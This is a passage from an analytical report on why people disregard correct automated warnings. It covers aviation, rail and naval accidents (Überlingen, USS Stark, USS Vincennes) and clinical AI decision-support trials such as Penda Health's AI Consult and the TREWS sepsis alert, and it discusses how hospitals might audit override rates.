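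Distrust explains little of this. Staff isolated the warning system because it was broken, and the company let the train stay in service without it. The protection system's troubled history may have made managers less keen to insist on it, but the driver hadn't rejected it as unreliable, and he hadn't chosen to drive with two disabled safeguards over someone's objections. The company's decision mattered more, because it could have required a working system before a train left the station, as it did after the crash.

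Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter but later dropped the case. The company paid a fine of £1.5 million under health and safety law. John Uff's public inquiry examined the maintenance and operating rules as well as what happened in the cab. If it had examined only the missed signals, other trains could still have run with the same equipment switched off.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 airliner were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany on crossing courses. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that coordinates between aircraft so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The aircraft collided near the town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

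*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigator, the BFU, found that the air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger too late. He told the Tupolev crew to descend. Moments later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. The Boeing's pilots began to respond in about two seconds, while the Tupolev's continued to follow the controller. Both aircraft were descending when they collided, 36 seconds after the Boeing received its instruction.

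TCAS passes all three parts of the test. The collision happened at 34,890 feet, so the Boeing had descended about 1,100 feet. The Tupolev would have passed roughly that far above it by staying level, and farther above it if the crew had followed the TCAS instruction to climb.

The Boeing crew followed the first TCAS instruction and, fourteen seconds later, another to descend faster. They died because the other crew did not follow TCAS. When a system coordinates several people, one person who ignores it can make it dangerous for the others to obey. By contrast, when a nurse ignores the deterioration score, the patients on the next ward are no worse off.

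The Tupolev crew noticed the TCAS instruction to climb. One pilot pointed it out, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. They followed the controller. The BFU found that the international rules on TCAS, and the national rules and manuals based on them, were incomplete and partly contradictory. A crew could have trusted TCAS completely and still descended if they believed that a controller's order came first, so this crew's choice does not necessarily show a preference for people over machines.

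The European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol said after the investigators' report that TCAS instructions take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. As the headline indicates, the investigators criticised the Tupolev's pilots and the controllers. The controller didn't know what instructions TCAS had given either crew until 13 seconds before the collision, when the Boeing's pilots reported their descent.

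The controller was also doing the work of two people. The roster showed two controllers on duty, but his employer had for years tolerated an arrangement in which one worked on quiet nights while the other rested, so only one was watching the radar. Human safeguards can therefore be missing in the same way as automatic ones.

### Warships with inactive defences

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the jet on radar and warned it by radio. But the automatic anti-missile gun was on standby, and the crew readied the ship's decoys too late.

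The Stark is a weaker example than Überlingen. It plausibly meets the first two parts of the test, but the third is uncertain because nobody can say with confidence that the gun would have worked. The gun was mounted near the stern, and the ship's structure blocked its view forward, so the captain might have had to turn the ship as well as switch the gun to automatic.

The navy's inquiry blamed the ship's officers for failing to prepare for an attack. But they had little reason to expect one from Iraq, which was at war with Iran and which the United States then treated as friendly. That was reason enough to leave the gun on standby, even if they trusted it. Something similar happened to the Israeli corvette INS Hanit in July 2006, when a Hezbollah missile killed four of its crew off Lebanon. Its missile defences weren't active because the Israeli navy hadn't expected Hezbollah to have such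 a weapon.

A captain also has more reason to leave an automatic weapon on standby than a collision warning, because the weapon might shoot at the wrong aircraft in crowded waters. Always keeping it active reduces the risk from an attack but makes that mistake more likely.

The Stark's captain lost his command. The next year Will Rogers, the captain of another American warship in the Gulf, had to decide whether an approaching aircraft was hostile. The magazine Sojourners pointed out soon afterwards that he certainly knew what had happened to the Stark.

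### The dispute over the Vincennes

Rogers commanded the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its crew thought the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack them.

Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that rejecting a machine can be as harmful as over-trusting one. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew overruled it and relied on their own mistaken judgement. If this account is right, this is the clearest and deadliest case here of people overruling a correct system.

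The navy's own inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a different version, in which Aegis didn't label the aircraft an airliner but recorded facts from which the crew could have worked this out. The defence secretary approved the inquiry's findings, with some modifications, in August 1988 (the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988)). According to a naval history reproduced in Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, the aircraft was climbing and sending only a type of identification signal that airliners use. Military aircraft can send that type of signal too, so it strongly suggested an airliner but didn't prove it.

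The crew told Rogers that the aircraft was descending towards the ship at 450 knots. The ship's computer records showed that it was climbing and flying much slower than the crew had estimated, according to an ABC News account relayed in the Los Angeles Times' *Human Error Reportedly Cited in Downing of Iranian Airbus*, which was published before the inquiry's report came out.

Part of the explanation may be how Aegis numbered the aircraft it was tracking. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers asked for an update on track 4474, the number he knew the airliner by. By then the computer had changed the airliner's number to 4131, which another ship was using for it, and had reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet descending towards an aircraft carrier. The answer, that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, correctly described the jet rather than the airliner Rogers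 was asking about.

If that exchange decided the matter, nobody rejected the system's output. Rogers asked for it, received it accurately and believed it, and a confusing feature of Aegis helped to mislead him. But the swapped numbers may not fully explain the mistake. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper from the US Naval Postgraduate School, treats them as one possible reason for the confusion over whether the airliner was climbing. The correct altitude was also available throughout under the new number, and the crew were already convinced that they were watching an F-14.

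The inquiry put more weight on the people than on the numbering. Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The report said that "stress, task fixation and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. People who unconsciously distort data think they are reading it correctly, so a sailor could do this while trusting the equipment completely, unlike someone who sees a correct answer and refuses to believe it.

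Too much faith in Aegis may also have removed a chance to prevent the attack. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, saw the aircraft climbing gradually and detected none of the electronic emissions he would have expected from an F-14, so he concluded that it was an airliner. But he assumed that the Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had better information, and he did not share his conclusion.

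Later writers describe the case in incompatible ways. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, first writes that Aegis misidentified the airliner, then that the system performed as designed and operators misread ambiguous signals. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* uses the conflicting reports, hearings and studies of the shootdown to show how hard such an event is to reconstruct.

The altitude reading was right and available in time, but whether it would have changed the outcome is disputed. Admiral William Crowe, then the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the crew's errors weren't decisive, even taken together. But Crowe was defending his own service, and a captain who knew the aircraft was climbing would have had much less reason to fire, because an attacking fighter is unlikely to climb steadily as it approaches. The reading probably would have mattered, but the case is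 weak evidence of algorithm aversion.

| Accident and system | Right and in time? | Would heeding it have changed the outcome? | Was distrust the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guam, controllers' alarm | Yes, with 64 seconds to spare | Very probably | Yes, because of false alarms |
| Guam, cockpit "minimums" call | Yes, with 12 seconds to spare | Probably, if the crew had climbed at once | No sign of it |
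| Southall, train protection | Yes | Yes | Not on the driver's part |
| Überlingen, TCAS | Yes, with 36 seconds to spare | Yes | Unclear, since the rules conflicted |
| USS Stark, automatic gun | Plausibly | Uncertain | No, the crew didn't expect an attack |
| USS Vincennes, altitude reading | Yes | Probably, but disputed | No sign of it |

Distrust is clearly the reason only for the silenced alarm at Guam, where the controllers' complaint was largely accurate. Investigators who find that staff disregarded a system therefore shouldn't assume that the staff distrusted it.

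### Why cases involving modern AI are hard to see

Few public accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe, in comparable detail, an accident that followed a disregarded AI output. This is only weak evidence that such accidents are rare, because full investigations take a long time. The report on Überlingen appeared 22 months after the collision, and the one on Guam took more than two years, so a similar inquiry into an accident in late 2026 might not finish until 2029.

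Most of the harm probably happens outside the crashes that attract an inquiry. When a hospital patient deteriorates overnight and dies, staff can usually attribute the death to an illness, and no one may ask what score the system displayed. The 22 cardiac arrests that Copenhagen dispatchers failed to recognise despite a visible alert came to light because researchers were running a trial. Even the trial couldn't show which of those patients would have lived if dispatchers had acted on the alert.

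Investigators also need records that often don't exist. An airliner's recorders capture what the crew said and what the aircraft did, so we know that the first officer at Guam heard the descent warning and dismissed it. A hospital's software may record that an alert appeared, but not whether the nurse read it, doubted it or was helping another patient. Kreps warns that military AI systems can lack reliable logs, leaving commanders unable to trace the information behind a recommendation or work out what went wrong. The use of unapproved tools is harder still to investigate, because the organisation may not know that anyone consulted them.

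A system that is switched off produces no warnings for investigators to examine. At Guam, investigators could restore the alarm's original settings and calculate when it would have sounded. That may be impossible with a modern AI model if the supplier has since replaced it, or if nobody saved the data it would have received. Investigators could test the current version, but its output wouldn't show what the old version would have produced.

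People also tend to worry more about users who believe an AI system than about users who don't, because, as Kahn and colleagues note, AI errors are often plausible but false. An international declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training to reduce automation bias. An investigator with that risk in mind will ask whether staff followed a wrong recommendation, but may not look for a correct one that they ignored. People tend to blame inaction less than action, which gives investigators even less reason to look.

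Hindsight can inflate the number of deaths attributed to dismissed alerts. After a patient dies, a reviewer who searches the records will often find an alert that fits what happened, particularly if the system produced hundreds that week. To judge the dismissal fairly, she would also have to count the similar alerts that staff dismissed for patients who recovered.

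## What restores justified use

When someone dies after staff ignored a warning, managers often tell staff to pay more attention to the system. This helps only if staff then rely on the system more when it is right, without also relying on it more when it is wrong. Counting how often they use the system can't show whether this has happened, because the count includes both kinds of reliance.

Suppose the deterioration score raises 1,000 alarms on each of two wards in three months, and 200 of the alarms on each ward are for patients who need a doctor. At first, nurses on both wards call a doctor for 300 alarms, 120 of them true and 180 false. Managers of the first ward send stern emails, and calls rise to 600, 150 for true alarms and 450 for false ones. Managers of the second ward show nurses which earlier alarms were true. Calls there stay at 300, but 180 are now for true alarms and 120 for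 false ones.

The first ward would look better in a usage report, but only the second has achieved the aim. The first ward's nurses have become worse at telling true alarms from false ones. They used to answer true alarms at 2.7 times the rate of false ones, and now the ratio is only 1.3. The emails may still have been worthwhile by the rule for heeding an alarm, if missing a patient is more than nine times as bad as calling a doctor unnecessarily.

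### Letting users adjust the output

In a 2018 follow-up to their work on algorithm aversion, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people make small changes to a model's predictions. Even this much control made participants significantly more willing to use the model, and their predictions improved. The participants had no information about how the model worked, so Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested whether explaining it would also help, or would make the control unnecessary.

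Researchers asked 280 people online to predict how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour, based on the weather, the time and the type of day. Average demand was 190 bicycles, and participants knew that a model's predictions were off by 80 on average. One group could either use the model's predictions unchanged or work alone. A second group had the same choice but could change each prediction by up to 50 bicycles. A third always saw the predictions and could change them freely. About half the participants also saw charts of how each factor, such as temperature, affected the model's predictions.

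Among people who could make limited changes, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% of those who couldn't change anything. The charts made no significant difference, with 63.9% choosing the model after seeing them and 60.2% without them. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 18, so the charts may still have had a useful effect. Participants saw them only once, before they knew they would have to choose. The charts also described the model in general, which is much less useful than showing a nurse that a score of 80 comes mainly from a mistyped blood pressure.

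Participants in the group that couldn't change the model's predictions missed by 128 bicycles on average, counting those who worked alone. The average was 110 for the group allowed limited changes and 100 for the group with complete freedom. Those who could change the predictions seem to have done better mostly because more of them used a good model. If those who refused the model did equally badly in the first two groups, those who used it with limited changes missed by about 85, close to the model's own 80. But some people did improve on the model. Of the 165 who could see and change its predictions, 67 beat it, compared with one of the 68 who worked alone.

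The experiment shows that control increases reliance on a model that is better than most of its users. It doesn't show that users would still reject a bad model, and control might also make it more attractive. Bohlen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sele and Chugunova in which human involvement increased uptake of automated decisions but made them less accurate.

A hospital could let nurses raise or lower the deterioration score by ten points if they gave a reason, such as pain after surgery. The developer would then learn where the score tends to be wrong. But a nurse could also lower a 72 to a 69 to avoid an awkward call to a doctor, so the hospital would have to check what happened to patients just below the threshold for calling one.

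### Active support at Penda Health

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) addresses more directly the problem of staff who ignore correct warnings. It covers 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, Kenya, where clinical officers with three years of academic training and a one-year internship treat most patients. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, GPT-4o, funded the study and employed several of the researchers. GPT-4o was much weaker than current models.

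The tool, AI Consult, reads a clinician's notes during the visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red warning but can then carry on without changing anything. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. For the others it ran in "shadow mode", recording the warnings it would have given without showing them.

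Penda tracked the share of visits that were "left in red", meaning that at least one of the tool's final assessments was still red. At the start, this was 35% to 40% both for clinicians who had the tool and for those who didn't, so showing clinicians the warnings had made little difference. Penda's reviewers thought most of the red warnings were sound. In March the company began actively supporting the tool's use. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, training sessions covered real cases in which a warning had improved care, and clinicians learned how their left-in-red rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

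Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits for errors.

| Reduction in errors with the tool | First month | With active support |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Because Penda assigned the tool at random, the second column is good evidence that the tool and the support together reduced errors. The evidence that coaching made the difference is weaker. In the first month, Penda also adjusted the warning thresholds and fixed a fault that had slowed the tool, which brought the average response time under three seconds. Clinicians may have acted on more warnings simply because they now appeared in time. On a rough calculation, the difference between the two periods for treatment errors also falls just short of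 statistical significance.

The left-in-red rate is an imperfect target because clinicians can lower it by obeying wrong warnings as well as right ones. By the end, the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates had reached zero. That is good only if every red warning they received was correct or the tool withdrew the wrong ones after they added to their notes. Clinicians complained of some wrong warnings, including red ones for giving injections to patients who couldn't keep medicine down. Among the clinicians with the highest rates, the rate rose again towards the end despite the coaching.

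*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of almost the same tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's decision about the advice was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

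Partial use of the tool's advice seems to have been a bigger problem than refusal, and a simple override rate would not have shown this. The experts called 716 decisions unjustified, but clinicians rejected the advice completely in only 232 cases. In at least 484 of the unjustified decisions, therefore, the clinician had followed some or all of the advice.

The trial covered 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, whom the researchers randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Nobody added incentives or enforcement to get clinicians to use it. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and were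 more likely to record an appropriate treatment plan. The better plans may have helped patients slightly, or not at all within two weeks. A benefit would be hard to detect because most of these patients would have recovered anyway.

### Fewer and better-timed alerts

Penda's developers learned a lot about when to give advice, though they didn't test each change separately. An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when the clinician pressed a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. They then considered checking the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. But by then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. In the final version, the check ran whenever the clinician finished a section of the notes.

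Some unwanted warnings were unrelated to the quality of the model. In early tests, acknowledging one red warning triggered another check of notes the clinician was still writing, which produced more red warnings. Other warnings flagged real gaps in the patient's history, but the standard was unrealistic because filling every gap would have required much longer notes than the clinics normally kept. The developers fixed the loop and relaxed the standard. They also added the green tick because clinicians had been waiting to see whether a warning was coming.

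Across the studies reviewed by Draeger and colleagues, health workers asked for fewer sepsis alerts, explanations of what had triggered them, feedback on results, and no "hard stops" that block work until the worker responds. These are preferences rather than tested remedies, and Penda's red pop-up is a mild hard stop. Interrupting alerts worked better than passive ones in the suicide-screening trial, so a sensible compromise is to interrupt people only for serious warnings that are usually right, as Penda tried to do.

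The timing of an alert can matter more than its accuracy. Early in the Penda study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red warnings advising oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Red warnings didn't always display properly at that stage, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. If not, neither coaching nor a better model would have helped.

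### Sepsis systems that staff helped to build

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis detector from Johns Hopkins University, is the usual example of a system that hospitals introduced well. Mirugwe writes that nurses and intensive-care doctors helped develop it from the start. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports interviews with 20 clinicians who used TREWS at a 285-bed hospital, where it replaced an alert that popped up whenever a patient met fixed criteria for inflammation and organ dysfunction.

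Over two years at five hospitals, a doctor or other senior clinician evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts and confirmed 38% of those. This is encouraging because clinicians looked at most of the alerts but didn't accept them automatically. However, some of the alerts they dismissed were for patients who did have sepsis, particularly those with complex or unusual symptoms, so the pattern doesn't prove good judgement. The 89% can't be compared directly with the 13% reported for Epic's alerts, because the Epic figure counted acknowledgements rather than evaluations.

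The evidence that TREWS saved lives is observational. The main study followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours. If the quick response caused the whole difference, it saved about one patient in 30.

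But, as in the Korean study of DeepCARS alerts at Inha, nobody assigned patients to a quick or slow response. Clinicians probably confirmed the alert sooner when a patient had obvious sepsis and the ward was quiet, and those conditions could themselves improve survival, even after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were. The study also compared quick responses to TREWS with slower ones, so it doesn't show what would have happened without the system. It was a cohort study and can't establish that TREWS reduced deaths, although Mirugwe calls it a trial and the 2025 review says it demonstrated a reduction.

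The randomised trial in a Thai emergency department, which tested a different system, found that alerts sped up treatment. According to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, the share of patients given antibiotics was about 8 percentage points higher with alerts after one hour and 5.5 points higher after three, so some of the benefit came from treating patients sooner rather than finding patients whom staff would have missed. Only three of the 11 studies in that review measured what happened to care or patients after a hospital introduced alerts.

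It is also unclear how much of TREWS's success came from involving nurses and doctors. Mirugwe thinks it was a major factor, but acknowledges that TREWS and the Epic model also differed in their training data, in what they were designed to predict and in the support hospitals gave them. To isolate the effect of involving staff, researchers would have to introduce the same model at several hospitals and involve staff at only some of them.

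### Purchasing, reporting and consultation

Organisations can also change how they buy systems and hear about faults. They could make users' acceptance a condition of purchase, with a minimum set in advance, which the army never did for its IVAS headset. A survey score alone would be a poor condition, because people sometimes rely on systems they distrust, and staff who fear for their jobs may give a good system low marks. A hospital buying a tool that scores patients' risk of deterioration could instead hold back part of the payment until nurses had used it for three months, then check whether they found deteriorating patients sooner and whether they still opened the tool when free not to.

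Buyers also need a way to hear bad news that doesn't depend on each layer of management passing it up. Steckler recommends anonymous channels through which US troops could report failing systems or outdated methods without fear of reprisal, and suggests asking experienced leaders to assess new technology during the training courses they already attend. He thinks candid feedback might have led the army to change or abandon its pairing of Apache helicopters and Shadow drones much earlier. That is plausible, but he doesn't test any of these proposals. Anonymity also gives little protection in a small unit, where everyone knows who operates the drone, so those who report faults may need a rule against retaliation.

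Penda's reporting system is one such channel, and it provides information that managers could not get from overall error rates alone. Any employee can raise a safety concern, and the company's quality team examines each one. Employees filed 12 reports during the study. In six, the tool's warnings might have prevented or reduced harm if clinicians had seen and followed them. In three others, the tool had failed to suggest a safer course.

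Clinicians could also rate each of the tool's responses with a thumbs up or down. The share of negative ratings fell from about 13% in the first two weeks to between 4% and 7% later. The developers may have fixed the worst faults by then, but clinicians rated only one response in eight, and those who disliked the tool may have stopped rating it.

Recording why people override a system helps managers interpret the override rate. A visit left in red at Penda could mean that the clinician hadn't seen the warning, hadn't read it or had decided not to follow it. A short list of reasons can show which overrides were deliberate, but it adds work, and a tired nurse may always pick the first item. Hospitals can limit the work by asking for reasons only when someone dismisses a serious warning, and can look for careless answers by checking a sample against the patients' notes.

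Consulting staff before rollout can't reveal every problem. Penda tested AI Consult thoroughly in advance, but only learned how slow it could be by watching clinicians at work, because the delays appeared when many of them used it at once.

| Measure | Evidence that it improves use |
|---|---|
| Acceptance as a condition of purchase | Auditors criticised its absence from the IVAS programme, but didn't test its effect |
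| Channels for bad news | Penda used them alongside many other changes; Steckler recommends anonymous ones |
| Recorded reasons for overrides | Hospitals already use them to understand overrides, which doesn't show that they improve decisions |
| Protection for people who report faults | Steckler recommends it without testing it |
| Consultation with staff | Part of the work on AI Consult and TREWS, but neither study isolated its effect |

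### A tool that staff override 80% of the time

Suppose the deterioration score raises 1,000 alarms in three months and nurses decide against calling a doctor for 800 of them. Managers could respond by retraining the nurses, changing the software, reorganising the ward or cancelling the contract. The 80% override rate gives them no reason to prefer one of these over another.

To choose, the hospital needs to know when each alarm appeared, when somebody opened it, what the nurse did and what reason she gave. It also needs the patient's notes up to that moment, which show whether a doctor already knew about the problem. Two experienced clinicians then review a random sample of 200 overridden alarms and 100 that the nurses followed. Using only the information available at the time, they judge whether each patient needed a doctor. If they knew what happened next, they would tend to count a true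 alarm as false whenever quick treatment prevented a collapse.

Suppose the results, scaled up to all 800 overrides, look like this:

| What the reviewers find | Overrides | What to fix |
|---|---|---|
| The patient didn't need a doctor | 480 | The tool |
| A doctor already knew and was treating the patient | 160 | The tool, so that it stops repeating known problems |
| The patient needed a doctor, but nobody opened the alarm in time | 100 | The workflow |
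| The nurse read the alarm in time and wrongly dismissed it | 60 | The training |

In 640 of the 800 cases, nurses were right not to call, and training could have prevented only 60 of the mistakes. If managers had ordered nurses to override less, most of the extra calls would have been pointless. The 100 unopened alarms need a different remedy, such as sending them to a phone the nurse carries instead of a terminal at the end of the corridor.

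The estimate of 60 mistaken dismissals is based on only 15 alarms in the sample, so the true number could plausibly be from about 40 to 95. Reviewer disagreement adds uncertainty. At Penda, pairs of physicians agreed on whether a visit contained a treatment error only somewhat more often than chance, scoring 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both reviewers should examine every alarm in the sample, and the hospital should treat their disagreements as uncertain cases rather than as errors by the nurse.

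The hospital also needs the results for the 200 alarms that nurses followed. Suppose 140 of those patients needed a doctor and no doctor knew yet, while the other 60 didn't need one. Nurses then acted on 140 of the 300 alarms that were both true and new (47%) and 60 of the 540 false ones (11%). Any change should raise the first percentage without raising the second.

The override rate could stay high even if everything went well. Suppose the developer stops the 160 repeated alarms and gives the model better information, which removes half of the 480 false alarms that nurses overrode and no true alarms. That leaves 600 alarms. If nurses behave as before, they override 400 of them, or 67%. If the hospital also completely solves the workflow and training problems, nurses still correctly override the 240 remaining false alarms, or 40%.

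Withdrawing the tool makes sense if staff rarely learn anything new from it, or if the time spent on it would help patients more elsewhere. The audit can suggest this, but a fairer test is to show the alarms for a randomly chosen half of patients and hide them for the rest, as the Copenhagen researchers did. If doctors reach both groups equally quickly, even after the hospital has fixed the delays, the tool isn't helping. The trial must be large enough to detect a worthwhile difference, and hiding alarms is risky. In the Penda study, a young adult with chest pain died after the AI tool there had produced red warnings that the clinician, who was in the comparison group, couldn't see. A hospital should therefore hide alarms only when it doesn't know whether they help. If it cut the nurses' rounds when it bought the tool, it should restore them before hiding any alarms or switching the tool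 off.
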